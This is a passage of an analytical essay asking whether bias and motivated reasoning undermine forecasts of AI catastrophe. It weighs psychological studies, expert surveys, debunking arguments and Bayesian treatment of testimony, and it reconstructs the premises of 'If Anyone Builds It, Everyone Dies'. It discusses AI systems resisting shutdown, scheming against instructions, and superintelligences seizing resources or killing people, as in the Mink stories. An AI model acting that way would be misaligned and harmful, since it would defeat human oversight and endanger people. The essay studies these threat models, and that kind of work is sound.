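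The evidence for commitment is stronger. In the experiments that Kunda reviews, researchers got people to act against their own opinions, for instance by arguing for a policy they opposed. Many then changed their opinions to match, but only if they had acted freely, could have foreseen the bad consequences, and had no other way to feel good about themselves. Kunda concludes that they wanted to believe they were not fools.

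Many people in the AI dispute have reason to want their own view to be right. Someone who has spent ten years warning about superintelligence would look foolish if the danger turned out to be imaginary, and so would someone who has spent ten years building it if the danger turned out to be real. Coxon gave up his unvested stock when he resigned, which is good evidence that he believed what he said at the time. But that sacrifice also gives him a stronger motive to go on believing it, so it is better evidence of his opinion in September 2026 than of any opinion he gives in later years.

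Group loyalty could keep a whole community committed. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, gave people arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants argued back against the ones they disagreed with and accepted the ones they agreed with uncritically. This doesn't seem to be a weakness of one political side, since *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* found liberals and conservatives similarly motivated to deny science that conflicted with their attitudes. Loyalty explains how a belief survives in a group better than how the group acquired it. To explain the pessimism of the rationalists in this way, a critic needs a further story about why they settled on disaster in the first place, when a community of people who love technology might more naturally have settled on paradise. (Quite a few of them started there.)

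Forecasters might be drawn to disaster partly because it is interesting. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people's values affect what they believe about science, says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence in a way that favours exciting conclusions. "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will cure every disease" are both more exciting than "AI will make some things better and others worse", so this motive could push a forecaster towards either extreme. Kahan also warns readers against seeing motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with them, which would itself be motivated reasoning.

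### Wishful thinking and the optimism bias

If people were generally too optimistic, a sceptic's low estimate would deserve more suspicion than a pessimist's high one. The classic evidence for such optimism comes from Neil Weinstein (1980), who asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good things were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad things less likely.

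Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) argued that results like these could be a statistical artefact. Suppose, for example, that a disease will strike 5 people in a group of 100, and that every one of them somehow knows who. The average risk is 5%. The 95 who will stay healthy correctly say that their own risk is below average, and the other 5 correctly say that theirs is above it. If they answer on a scale from −3, for "much less likely than average", to +3, for "much more likely", the group's mean answer is:

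(95 × −3 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −2.7

The group looks very optimistic, although nobody in it has made a mistake. The answers would have balanced in percentage points, because 95 people are 5 points below the average and 5 people are 95 points above it, but the scale records both gaps as the same size. Rare misfortunes tend to produce this pattern, and questionnaires like Weinstein's include many of them.

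A second line of research looked at how people change their minds. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate their risk of various misfortunes, told them how common each one really was, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that this was also an artefact, because they found no optimistic updating in five experiments when they compared people's revisions with what Bayes' rule required.

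The evidence for wishful thinking is stronger in studies where the forecasts can be checked. Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor (2011) collected weekly predictions from American football fans for a season. The fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams. They were still just as optimistic after four months, even though they saw the results every week and the researchers rewarded accuracy. An artefact of the scale can't explain this optimism, because the teams lost more than their fans expected.

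AI companies have fans of this kind, including their founders and investors, so some wishful thinking among them is likely. Weinstein's method can't measure how much, because human extinction would kill everyone and nobody could be less at risk than the average person. The football study is a closer comparison, since a whole crowd shares the result, but fans get a new result each week and people who forecast extinction get none. The psychological research is therefore a reason to suspect the optimists of bias, but it doesn't show how far to adjust their estimates.

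### Who joins the field and who stays away

A group can have lopsided opinions even if no one in it reasons badly. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs studying its dangers, while people who don't are more likely to join a company that builds it. Psychologists call this self-selection. It only affects where people work, whereas motivated reasoning changes what they believe.

People continue to sort themselves by how worried they are after they are hired. When Kokotajlo and other worried researchers left OpenAI, the average level of worry in the company presumably fell, without anyone there changing their mind. If the same people then join safety organisations, the average there rises. The staff of safety organisations and AI companies are therefore both poor samples of what informed people think about AI risk.

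*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out what separates the camps. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Safety researchers made up 9%, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to and that paid for the study.

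Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. Then they said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Many did not know the safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Nearly two-thirds had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and just 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had even heard of it, which is a mistake that readers are likely to repeat.)

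People who knew the safety ideas were more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some differences look larger. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But the informed group contained only about 25 people.

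Field thinks scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety research than from rejecting it. He could be right. Instrumental convergence is an argument that an AI might not let people switch it off, and it can't have persuaded anyone who has never heard it.

The same correlation would appear, though, if the reading persuaded nobody. Suppose that in an invented group of 100 researchers, 30 are worried about AI from the start. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so suppose 60% of them do, against 20% of the others. The readers would then be 18 worried people and 14 unworried ones, so 56% of them would be worried. Only 12 of the 68 non-readers, or 18%, would be. A survey of this group would find a strong link between knowledge and concern, entirely because worried people were more likely to choose to read about the subject. Similarly, people who can explain the doctrine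 of the Trinity are more likely to be Christians, but few people would treat that as evidence for the doctrine.

Field's survey also included an experiment that might have separated these explanations. He asked respondents for their opinions before and after they read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology or AI, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If the sceptics lacked information, the warnings should have changed their opinions more than the article did. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and even very different texts had similar effects. Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to change their minds.

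This is weak evidence against the view that sceptics need only hear the arguments. Each text took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text. A stronger test would give a randomly chosen half of a group a full course on AI safety, including its critics' arguments, and measure everyone's opinions a year later.

Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer his email. He tries to reduce the problem by reporting safety researchers, academics and industry staff separately. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, the academics 3.27 and the industry staff 3.57. Either self-selection into jobs or learning on the job could produce this pattern. The percentages imply only about eight safety researchers,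 so a couple of unusual people could have changed their average noticeably.

The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. If sceptics cited this as evidence that the pessimists don't understand the technology, they would be making the same jump from a correlation that Field makes about sceptics.

Temperament could also influence who joins the field, and several critics assume that it does, but the evidence is thin. Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues (2024) gave personality questionnaires to members of the public and found that more agreeable people had more positive attitudes to AI, while people inclined to believe conspiracy theories had more negative ones. But someone's attitude to AI can differ from their forecast of what it will do. Plenty of people dislike chatbots without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe, and many pessimists use chatbots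 all day. To support the critics' assumption, someone would need to measure anxiety or gloominess in the people who make the forecasts, preferably before they took up the subject, because years of believing that the world may end could make a cheerful person anxious.

### What a biased forecaster would do differently

An accusation of bias is weak unless it predicts something the forecaster would not do if they were following the evidence. The research suggests several such predictions, and all of them apply to optimists too.

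If a gloomy temperament explains a forecaster's pessimism about AI, the forecaster should also overestimate other risks, such as nuclear war, economic collapse and personal misfortune. Pessimism about AI alone needs another explanation. Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for building advanced AI would be odd in a man who always expects the worst. A critic can reply that commitment explains his later views, but that is a different charge and needs a different test.

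Unequal scrutiny would be fairly easy to test by copying the death penalty experiment. Researchers could write two descriptions of a study of an AI model, identical except that the model obeys its instructions in one and schemes against them in the other. They would give each person in a mixed group of pessimists and sceptics one version at random, and ask them to rate the study's methods. Biased readers would rate the methods higher when they liked the result. Apparently nobody has done this with well-known AI forecasters of either kind. Field's reading test isn't a substitute, because his texts differed in much more than their conclusions. Even if the experiment found bias, it would face the old objection that readers with strong prior beliefs are entitled to be somewhat suspicious of a surprising finding, so the researchers would also have to ask how surprising each reader found the study's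 result.

We would also expect a biased forecaster to respond slowly to new evidence. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute came close to testing this when it had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss their differences for weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. In terms of odds, both changes were small.

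Stubbornness on both sides would explain that, but so would a lack of useful evidence. The two groups had heard most of each other's arguments before, and an argument that someone has already taken into account should not change their view again. For a fair test, the forecasters would have to say in advance which events would change their estimates and by how much, and someone would have to check whether they followed through. Pinker made no such commitment before he admitted having underestimated language models, so nobody can say how much that admission should have changed his view.

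The direction in which an estimate changes can also be a sign of bias. A forecaster who expects to be more worried next year already has a reason to be more worried today, so estimates that follow the evidence should not drift in a way the forecaster could have predicted. An estimate that rises five years running may just reflect five years of bad news. But if it rises even in years when the news was reassuring by the forecaster's own earlier standards, something other than evidence is probably influencing it. The same is true if a company's estimate of the danger falls before each product launch.

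The most direct test of the motives in the previous section is whether estimates change with rewards. If attention makes people more alarmist, as Ng's theory holds, they should give lower figures in private. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues got no publicity for their individual answers, and their median was still 5–10%. This is good evidence that estimates of that size don't depend on attention, but little evidence either way about estimates of 95%.

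The influence of money could be tested in a similar way. Yudkowsky and the Mechanize founder could each point to opinions that came before the money, but they are only two people, and they chose their own evidence. A researcher could instead collect the dated public statements of everyone who moved between AI companies, safety organisations and universities, and check when their estimates changed. If the estimates shifted only after the move, that would suggest that the new job was changing people's minds, whereas if they shifted beforehand, people were probably choosing jobs to fit what they already believed. Forecasting sites could run a simpler test by asking the same people for a signed estimate and an anonymous one, in random order and some months apart, so that few would remember the first number when they gave the second.

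## Whether a biased source counts against a claim

Suppose researchers ran those tests and found that AI-risk pessimists do give higher figures when they sign their names. How much that bias should count against their claims about AI depends mostly on whether a listener can check their reasons or has to take them on trust. Some people are wrong to dismiss the bias on the grounds that a claim is true or false whoever makes it, and others are wrong to think it settles the matter.

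### From the genetic fallacy to the debunking argument

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim true or false by where it came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Even if the disease led Marx to his views on alienation, that would not reveal any flaw in them, and a critic would still have to find one in his reasons.

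In the 1940s, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis called a version of this fallacy Bulverism, after an imaginary inventor named Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains how they became so silly. Lewis's rule, in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, was to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong". If a man calculates that he has plenty of money in the bank, nobody can find out whether this is wishful thinking by studying his psychology. They have to do the sum themselves, and his psychology matters only if he got it wrong. People who heard Coxon's warning and asked only what he stood to gain didn't check whether the warning was correct.

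An ad hominem argument targets the person who makes a claim, and the circumstantial kind cites that person's situation, such as a job or an investment. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the philosopher Douglas Walton used "circumstantial" only for cases where people's circumstances clash with what they say, as when a parent who smokes tells a child not to. He treated accusations of bias separately, and thought that both kinds of argument could be reasonable. Defector's complaint that people who predict extinction keep working for AI companies is circumstantial in Walton's sense. The parent's smoking is a fair reason to wonder whether the parent is sincere, but it doesn't show that smoking is safe.

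A debunking argument is a more careful way to use the origins of a belief against it. Kahane sets it out like this:

- Causal premise: some process X explains why a person believes a claim.
- Epistemic premise: X is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

Tossing a coin is off track in this sense. Someone who used a coin to decide whether AI was dangerous would have no justification for the answer, even if it happened to be right. But many explanations of why someone holds a belief don't undermine it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

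### The premises applied to AI pessimism

A critic could use this argument against pessimists by replacing X with a gloomy temperament, the wish to seem perceptive or a life spent among rationalists.

Kahane holds that the causal premise is met only if the off-track process leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but nobody doubts relativity for that reason. Similarly, anxiety may explain why one tenant is the first in the building to smell gas, but there may still be a leak. Psychologists have identified motives that could push forecasters towards predicting disaster, but they haven't shown that these motives affect the well-known pessimists, let alone that they fully explain those people's beliefs.

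Critics sometimes try to support the causal premise by pointing out who benefits from a belief. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the claim that talk of extinction helps technology companies attract investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the talk had caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the money then made people more worried.

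A person's reasons for a belief can also change. Someone might start to fear AI at twelve after watching *The Terminator*, and twenty years later fear it because of experiments. Kahane calls this post hoc justification, and it defeats the causal premise unless the search for reasons was itself biased. Such bias is hard to rule out in either the forecaster or the critic, given Kunda's work on how people build a case for what they want to conclude.

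Whether the epistemic premise holds depends on which process the critic chooses. The wish to look clever would push a forecaster towards predicting disaster whether or not AI was dangerous, so it is off track. A community's influence is harder to classify. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer got the belief from other people, who ultimately got it from epidemiologists, and there is nothing wrong with that. The influence of the rationalists is off track only if they would have been alarmed however AI had turned out. Kahane describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would admire him just as much if he did the opposite. Yudkowsky's change from enthusiasm to alarm is some evidence that he isn't like her, although his views have moved in only one direction since then.

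If both premises hold for a particular pessimist, that person is not justified in expecting a catastrophe. The expectation could still be true, and other people could have good reasons for it. Kahane says that debunking a belief can at most raise the relative standing of the opposite belief.

Debunking arguments are strongest when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. Kahane has moral intuitions in mind, but forecasters of AI catastrophe also rely on judgement when they choose their starting odds. Evidence that temperament had set those odds would be a serious objection to the forecast. It wouldn't undermine instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI might resist being switched off, because anyone can examine the reasons for it, whatever its inventor's temperament.

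### What pessimists should do about their own influences

Pessimists can also ask these questions about themselves. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) starts with a worry raised by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he might believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

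Vavova calls a factor like this an irrelevant influence, because it affected the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly every belief has some irrelevant influences, so they can't all be reasons to give up a belief. Her rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

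Vavova illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. People watch a video, then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and conclude that pets do help. Afterwards they learn that for half of them the video contained hidden cues that made them misread the data. A participant might reason that pets obviously do help, so she must have seen the other video. Vavova rejects this reasoning because it relies on the very belief that is in doubt. The participant now has a 50% chance of having misread the data, and should be less confident in her conclusion.

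The gap that Field found between safety researchers and industry staff resembles Cohen's problem. Imagine a safety researcher who nearly took a job at an AI company, and who thinks that the two places are about equally good for learning the truth. On Vavova's rule she should lose some confidence, and so should whoever took the other job. She could keep her confidence if she had independent evidence that company staff judge worse, perhaps because they own shares. She couldn't argue that they must judge worse because they underrate the danger. (If she was already worried when she applied, the job isn't what influenced her, and she would have to ask the same questions about whatever did.)

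Vavova rejects a stricter rule that would require people to doubt any belief unless they could independently show that they were reliable. Under that rule, people would have to doubt almost all their beliefs, including any belief that pessimists are biased.

According to Vavova, White thinks that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they reveal disagreement. If he is right, pessimists who have already allowed for LeCun and Pinker disagreeing with them don't need to lower their confidence again because they spent years among rationalists. Vavova replies that a bias everyone shared would still be a problem, even though nobody would disagree. That seems right, and it is a good reason for a community not to be reassured by its own consensus.

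People who learn that an irrelevant factor influenced one of their beliefs need not change their minds immediately. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which the influence is worrying but not enough to justify giving up the belief. The influence is still a reason to re-examine the belief. Many people on both sides of the AI dispute are probably in this position.

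### The optimist and the accuser

A critic could make the same argument against optimists by saying that they expect AI to go well because they stand to make a fortune from it. A financial motive has no more bearing on whether a forecast is true than vanity does. The argument also has the same weakness, since some optimists held their views before they had anything to gain.

If both arguments succeeded, neither the pessimists nor the optimists would have a justified belief. Anyone who makes the bias charge to show that AI is safe would then have no grounds for a low estimate either. The arguments would support only those sceptics who say that nobody can give a meaningful number.

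Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of faculty and students at Boston University, think motivated reasoning leads writers, artists and academics to accept weak arguments against AI, because AI threatens their livelihoods. But they say this doesn't refute the arguments, and they go on to check them. One is that using chatbots seriously damages the environment. They put a year of heavy use at about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with the average American's total of 14 tonnes. If those figures are right, the argument is weak whether or not its supporters have a stake in the matter.

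They also quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who says that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers have a motive to dislike Uber, but they also know a lot about driving people around cities. The people with the most at stake often know the most, so a listener who ignores everyone with a stake in AI will be left with few experts.

The accuser may be biased as well. Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) reviews research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. People judge others by their behavior but look for their own biases through introspection, which doesn't reveal them. They also assume that they see the world as it is, and so conclude that any well-informed person who disagrees must be biased. In one study, students who opposed an American president's decision to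 invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than students who supported the decision did.

Ballantyne borrows a comparison with a pilot flying at high altitude. Lack of oxygen impairs people's judgement while they still feel clear-headed, so a pilot who feels fine still needs an instrument to rule it out. Similarly, a critic's feeling of having been fair to the pessimists is poor evidence of having been fair.

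Some accusations of bias do succeed. In another of Ballantyne's examples, you are at a high-school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you disagrees, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own, because parents are generally bad at judging their children. But Ballantyne adds that you should look for anything that might correct the bias. If the father judges such contests for a living and has been trained to avoid favouritism, his opinion might be worth a good deal. Similarly, a critic of Hinton would have to weigh his decades of research on neural networks along with any pleasure he takes in being a prophet.

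Ballantyne rules out what he calls the Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy, in which someone is convinced they are right and infers from this that a well-informed opponent must be biased. The strategy would let anyone dismiss any opponent, however expert, and is more or less what Lewis called Bulverism.

### What a warning is worth

People can check an argument no matter who makes it, but testimony, which they have to take on someone's word, is worth only as much as its source. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He wrote that once listeners have fully followed an argument, the speaker's authority should make no further difference to them. He admitted that in practice authority always matters somewhat, because a good authority is more likely to know of any evidence against the argument. AI forecasters usually offer a mixture of argument and testimony.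 Instrumental convergence is an argument, while Hubinger's "more than 10%" is mostly testimony, because readers can't recalculate the figure for themselves.

Bayes' rule shows how much bias should reduce the weight of testimony. Suppose a listener thinks some danger from AI has a 5% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 19. A careful expert would have a 90% chance of warning about the danger if it is real and a 10% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a warning changes the odds to 9 to 19, or about 32%. A biased expert is just as likely to warn of a real danger, but has a 60% chance of warning of an unreal one. The ratio is then only 1.5, and a warning raises the listener's probability to about 7%. If an expert has a 90% chance of warning in either case, the warning leaves the probability at 5%.

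| Expert | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate if the expert does not warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Biased towards alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7% | 1.3% |
| Warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% | 5% |

Bias can therefore make an expert's warning worthless as evidence, but it can't by itself make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. A warning would lower the probability only if the expert were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was, and bias alone wouldn't cause that. A listener who thought the expert was careful, and so went up to 32%, should come back down to 7% on learning of the bias. The drop only removes evidence that AI is dangerous, though it may feel like evidence that AI is safe. Someone who starts at 5% and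 drops to 1% on hearing that pessimists make their living from warnings has made a mistake.

The biased expert's silence is stronger evidence than the warning, because it divides the odds by 4, whereas the warning multiplies them by only 1.5. Reassurance therefore deserves attention when it comes from people known for alarm, as Coxon's and Hubinger's reassurance about current models does.

Listeners usually don't know whether an expert is biased. If they think the expert is equally likely to be careful or biased, the chance of a false warning averages 0.35, the likelihood ratio is about 2.6, and a warning raises their probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 12%. This is much closer to the 7% for a biased expert than to the 32% for a careful one, because biased experts give more warnings. Hearing a warning therefore raises the probability that the expert is biased from 50% to about 81%.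 A sceptic who becomes more suspicious of someone after an alarming forecast may be reasoning correctly, as long as the sceptic also becomes a little more worried about AI.

Warnings from several biased experts could still add up to a strong case. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a listener's probability for the claim from 5% to about 75%. But if all ten experts share one bias, their warnings are not independent, and the tenth adds very little to the first.

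All these probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any AI forecaster. But people who dismiss a warning completely are also assuming a number, a ratio of 1. In Hinton's case, that would mean he was just as likely to raise the alarm whether or not neural networks posed such a danger, which is a strong claim about someone who had spent his career developing them.

### Filtered evidence and missing counterarguments

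Testimony can mislead even when every expert is careful. Ballantyne notes that a wise juror expects a lawyer to find experts who support her side, and may discount what they say for that reason alone. Suppose a television producer wants a frightened scientist and calls ten careful experts with the probabilities given above. She is almost certain to find one who will warn of the danger if it is real, and she has a 65% chance even if it isn't, provided the experts make their mistakes independently. The viewer sees one honest and careful scientist, but the likelihood ratio for the warning is only about 1.5. It should raise the viewer's estimate from 5% to about 7%, the same as a warning from a biased scientist would.

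Philosophers and forecasters call this kind of evidence filtered, meaning that each item is true but someone has passed on only what favours one side. Yudkowsky explained in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) why people can't weigh such evidence without knowing about the filter. Imagine a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with each equally likely beforehand. Every head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and every tail halves them. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads.

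If the speaker decided in advance to report those three tosses, however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. But if the speaker reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails. The three heads double the odds three times and the seven tails halve them seven times, so the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

A one-sided case can therefore count against its own conclusion when listeners know how one-sided it is. If a lobbyist has a year and a large budget and comes back with three feeble arguments, there were probably no good ones to find. This is consistent with the rule that bias alone can't make a danger less likely, because the estimate falls due to the weakness of the case.

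The forecaster Nuño Sempere applied a similar idea to AI in 2023. He argued that people have put far more effort into finding arguments for AI risk than arguments against it, so the case for danger will look stronger than it is even if everyone involved is honest. Self-selection would explain the difference in effort, since people who find the idea silly usually work on something else. Swoboda and colleagues noticed the same imbalance in academic work. Philosophers and computer scientists had developed the case for existential risk at length, but sceptics had mostly replied in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts.

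In an invented example, there are 20 equally good arguments on each side, and researchers have so far found 18 of those for danger and 4 of those against. An evenly balanced question could easily produce this result if researchers had put more effort into looking for arguments for danger, but someone who only counted the arguments would think the case for danger overwhelming.

Sempere's point is a good reason not to be impressed by the number of arguments for AI risk, or by how quickly pessimists can answer an objection, but it is no reason to reject a particular argument that a reader has checked and found sound. A real danger would also attract more effort from people who believe in it than from people who doubt it. The chemists who thought that the gases in spray cans were destroying the ozone layer cared about the question much more than most people who doubted them, and the chemists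 were right. The best way to find out what is missing from the debate would be to pay capable people to look for the strongest arguments against AI risk, which AI companies could afford to do.

### What a costly statement shows

Common-law courts are wary of second-hand statements, but they make an exception for statements against interest. The theory is that people seldom risk their money or liberty by saying things they don't believe. This principle gives some reason to believe Coxon, who gave up his unvested stock, and Hinton, who gave up his position at Google in order to speak. Swoboda and colleagues report that Hinton left mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, but Hinton said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he said had acted responsibly.

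How far this should move a listener depends on what the listener suspected. Take the biased expert again, who would warn of an unreal danger with a probability of 0.6. Suppose 0.1 of that comes from honest mistakes and 0.5 from lies told for money or publicity. If the expert then resigns at a cost that no liar would pay, the listener can rule out the lies. The likelihood ratio goes back up to 9 and the estimate to 32%. But suppose all of the 0.6 comes from honest mistakes, which the expert makes because of friends, temperament or pride. The resignation then changes nothing, and the listener should stay at 7%. (This assumes that a sincere expert is as likely to resign over an imaginary danger as over a real one.)

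Coxon's lost stock is therefore a good answer to people who called his warning a marketing ploy, but not to Pinker's complaint that pessimists reason badly. Martyrs have died for religions that contradict each other, so many of them must have been wrong, even though they were presumably sincere.

It is also easy to overestimate how much people lose by resigning. Coxon's resignation brought him worldwide attention, which is a reward if Ng's theory is right. Hinton was 75 and already famous when he left Google, so he had less to lose than a 27-year-old researcher. Resignations are also filtered evidence, because newspapers report on the few employees who leave in alarm but not on the many who stay because they think the risk is small.

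It is often unclear whether an executive's statement serves the executive's interests. Amodei's call for a slowdown could help Anthropic or hurt it badly, and until listeners know which is more likely, they can't treat it as a statement against interest. Pinker's admission that he had underestimated language models is a clearer case. It could only embarrass him, so it is good evidence that he changed his mind about them.

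A witness's honesty matters most when they describe something they were well placed to observe. Coxon worked for three years among the people building AI, so if he is honest, he is probably right that many of them sincerely think it could kill everyone. He may, however, have talked mostly to colleagues who shared his worries. His honesty is much less help in judging his claim that a later system might actually kill everyone, because nobody has built that system.

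## Arguments in which every path leads to disaster

Nobody can test a forecast about superintelligence by observing a superintelligence, so readers have to judge the argument. Many find the best-known argument suspicious because it concludes that everyone dies whether the AI turns out slightly or very different from what its developers intended. It looks as though the writers chose the conclusion first. That suspicion can be fair, but many true claims are also supported by nearly all the evidence.

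### When the evidence should be one-sided

Yudkowsky distinguished questions of policy from questions of fact in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, a 2007 essay on the site Read the Sequences. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed shops that could sell banned products. Yudkowsky replied that some poor, badly educated mother of five would go into one, buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis, and die. People took this as an argument for regulation, but he meant it only as a prediction. Someone could accept it and still want the shops for the sake of liberty. A policy has many consequences, and there is no reason for them to be all good or all bad. A question of fact, such as whether life on Earth arose by natural selection, has one answer, so strong evidence should accumulate on one side.

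By this rule, a case for banning superintelligence that mentioned no downsides would be suspicious, but a one-sided case that superintelligence would kill everyone might not be. But a forecast rests on different evidence from a claim about what has already happened. Stefan Schubert, who took up Yudkowsky's distinction, explains that the evidence for natural selection is so lopsided because natural selection caused the things biologists cite as evidence for it. A future catastrophe hasn't caused anything yet, so forecasters have only a list of things that might bring it about or prevent it, such as training methods, rivalry between companies, and laws. These have separate origins, so we should expect some to make catastrophe more likely and others to make it less likely. Someone who forecast the outcome of a war and found that every factor favoured the same country would probably have missed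 something.

The exception is when one factor outweighs all the others. If a man falls out of an aeroplane without a parachute, nobody would call it biased to predict his death, even if the snow below is deep. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference in ability between a superintelligence and humanity is such a factor. A forecaster who has found one can list everything on the other side and explain why it is too small to matter. Failing to list any objections is therefore more of a warning sign than reaching an extreme conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares do fairly well by this standard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) says that in their online supplement they answer objections at length and admit that some historical comparisons make alignment look easier.

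### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The three founders of Mechanize complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never lay out their premises clearly and rely on parables instead. The complaint comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It is partly fair, but the argument isn't hard to extract. With the help of AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), it comes down to six premises:

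1. Companies grow AI systems by training them, which means automatically adjusting billions of numbers. Nobody can read those numbers and predict what the system will do.
2. Training a system to succeed makes it behave as if it wants things, and it will find ways round obstacles to get them.
3. What it ends up wanting will differ from what its developers were aiming for, in ways they cannot foresee. *(Carries the near-certainty.)*
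4. A superintelligence pursuing almost any such goal would take the resources that people need to live. *(Carries the near-certainty.)*
5. If people resisted, the superintelligence would win. *(Carries the near-certainty.)*
6. Developers get no second attempt with the first system that is able to kill everyone. *(Carries the near-certainty.)*

Together, these premises lead to the conclusion in the book's title. Few people in the dispute deny that companies grow AI systems rather than designing them part by part. Many also accept that AI agents increasingly behave as if they have goals, since companies are trying to sell agents that do. The other four premises are much more controversial. If each had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 66%. To be 95% sure of all four, a reader has to be almost 99% sure of each.

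Some people who like the argument stop short of certainty. The reviewer in *Book Review* accepts the thesis but would add "probably" before "dies". This weakens the thesis more than it seems to, because "probably" covers any chance above 50%, whereas MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise that training misses its target mainly by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but indirectly, by giving them tastes such as a liking for sugar. When people gained more control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Nobody watching early humans would have predicted this. An AI trained to make people express approval might similarly come to want something that has little to do with human welfare, and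 this would become obvious only once the AI had the power to get it.

The premise that a miss would be fatal doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. People destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect".

The book makes the same point with stories about Mink, a chatbot that its developers train to keep users chatting. Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten summarises four versions. In the simplest, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat with it happily for ever. In the next, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone. In the other two, it would rather read strings of nonsense or talk to angry partners. All four versions end in disaster, but they differ only in what Mink wants. Each assumes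 that Mink is superintelligent, that it pursues its goal without limit, and that nobody can stop it. The stories can't show how likely those assumptions are, though four disastrous endings can feel like overwhelming support for the conclusion.

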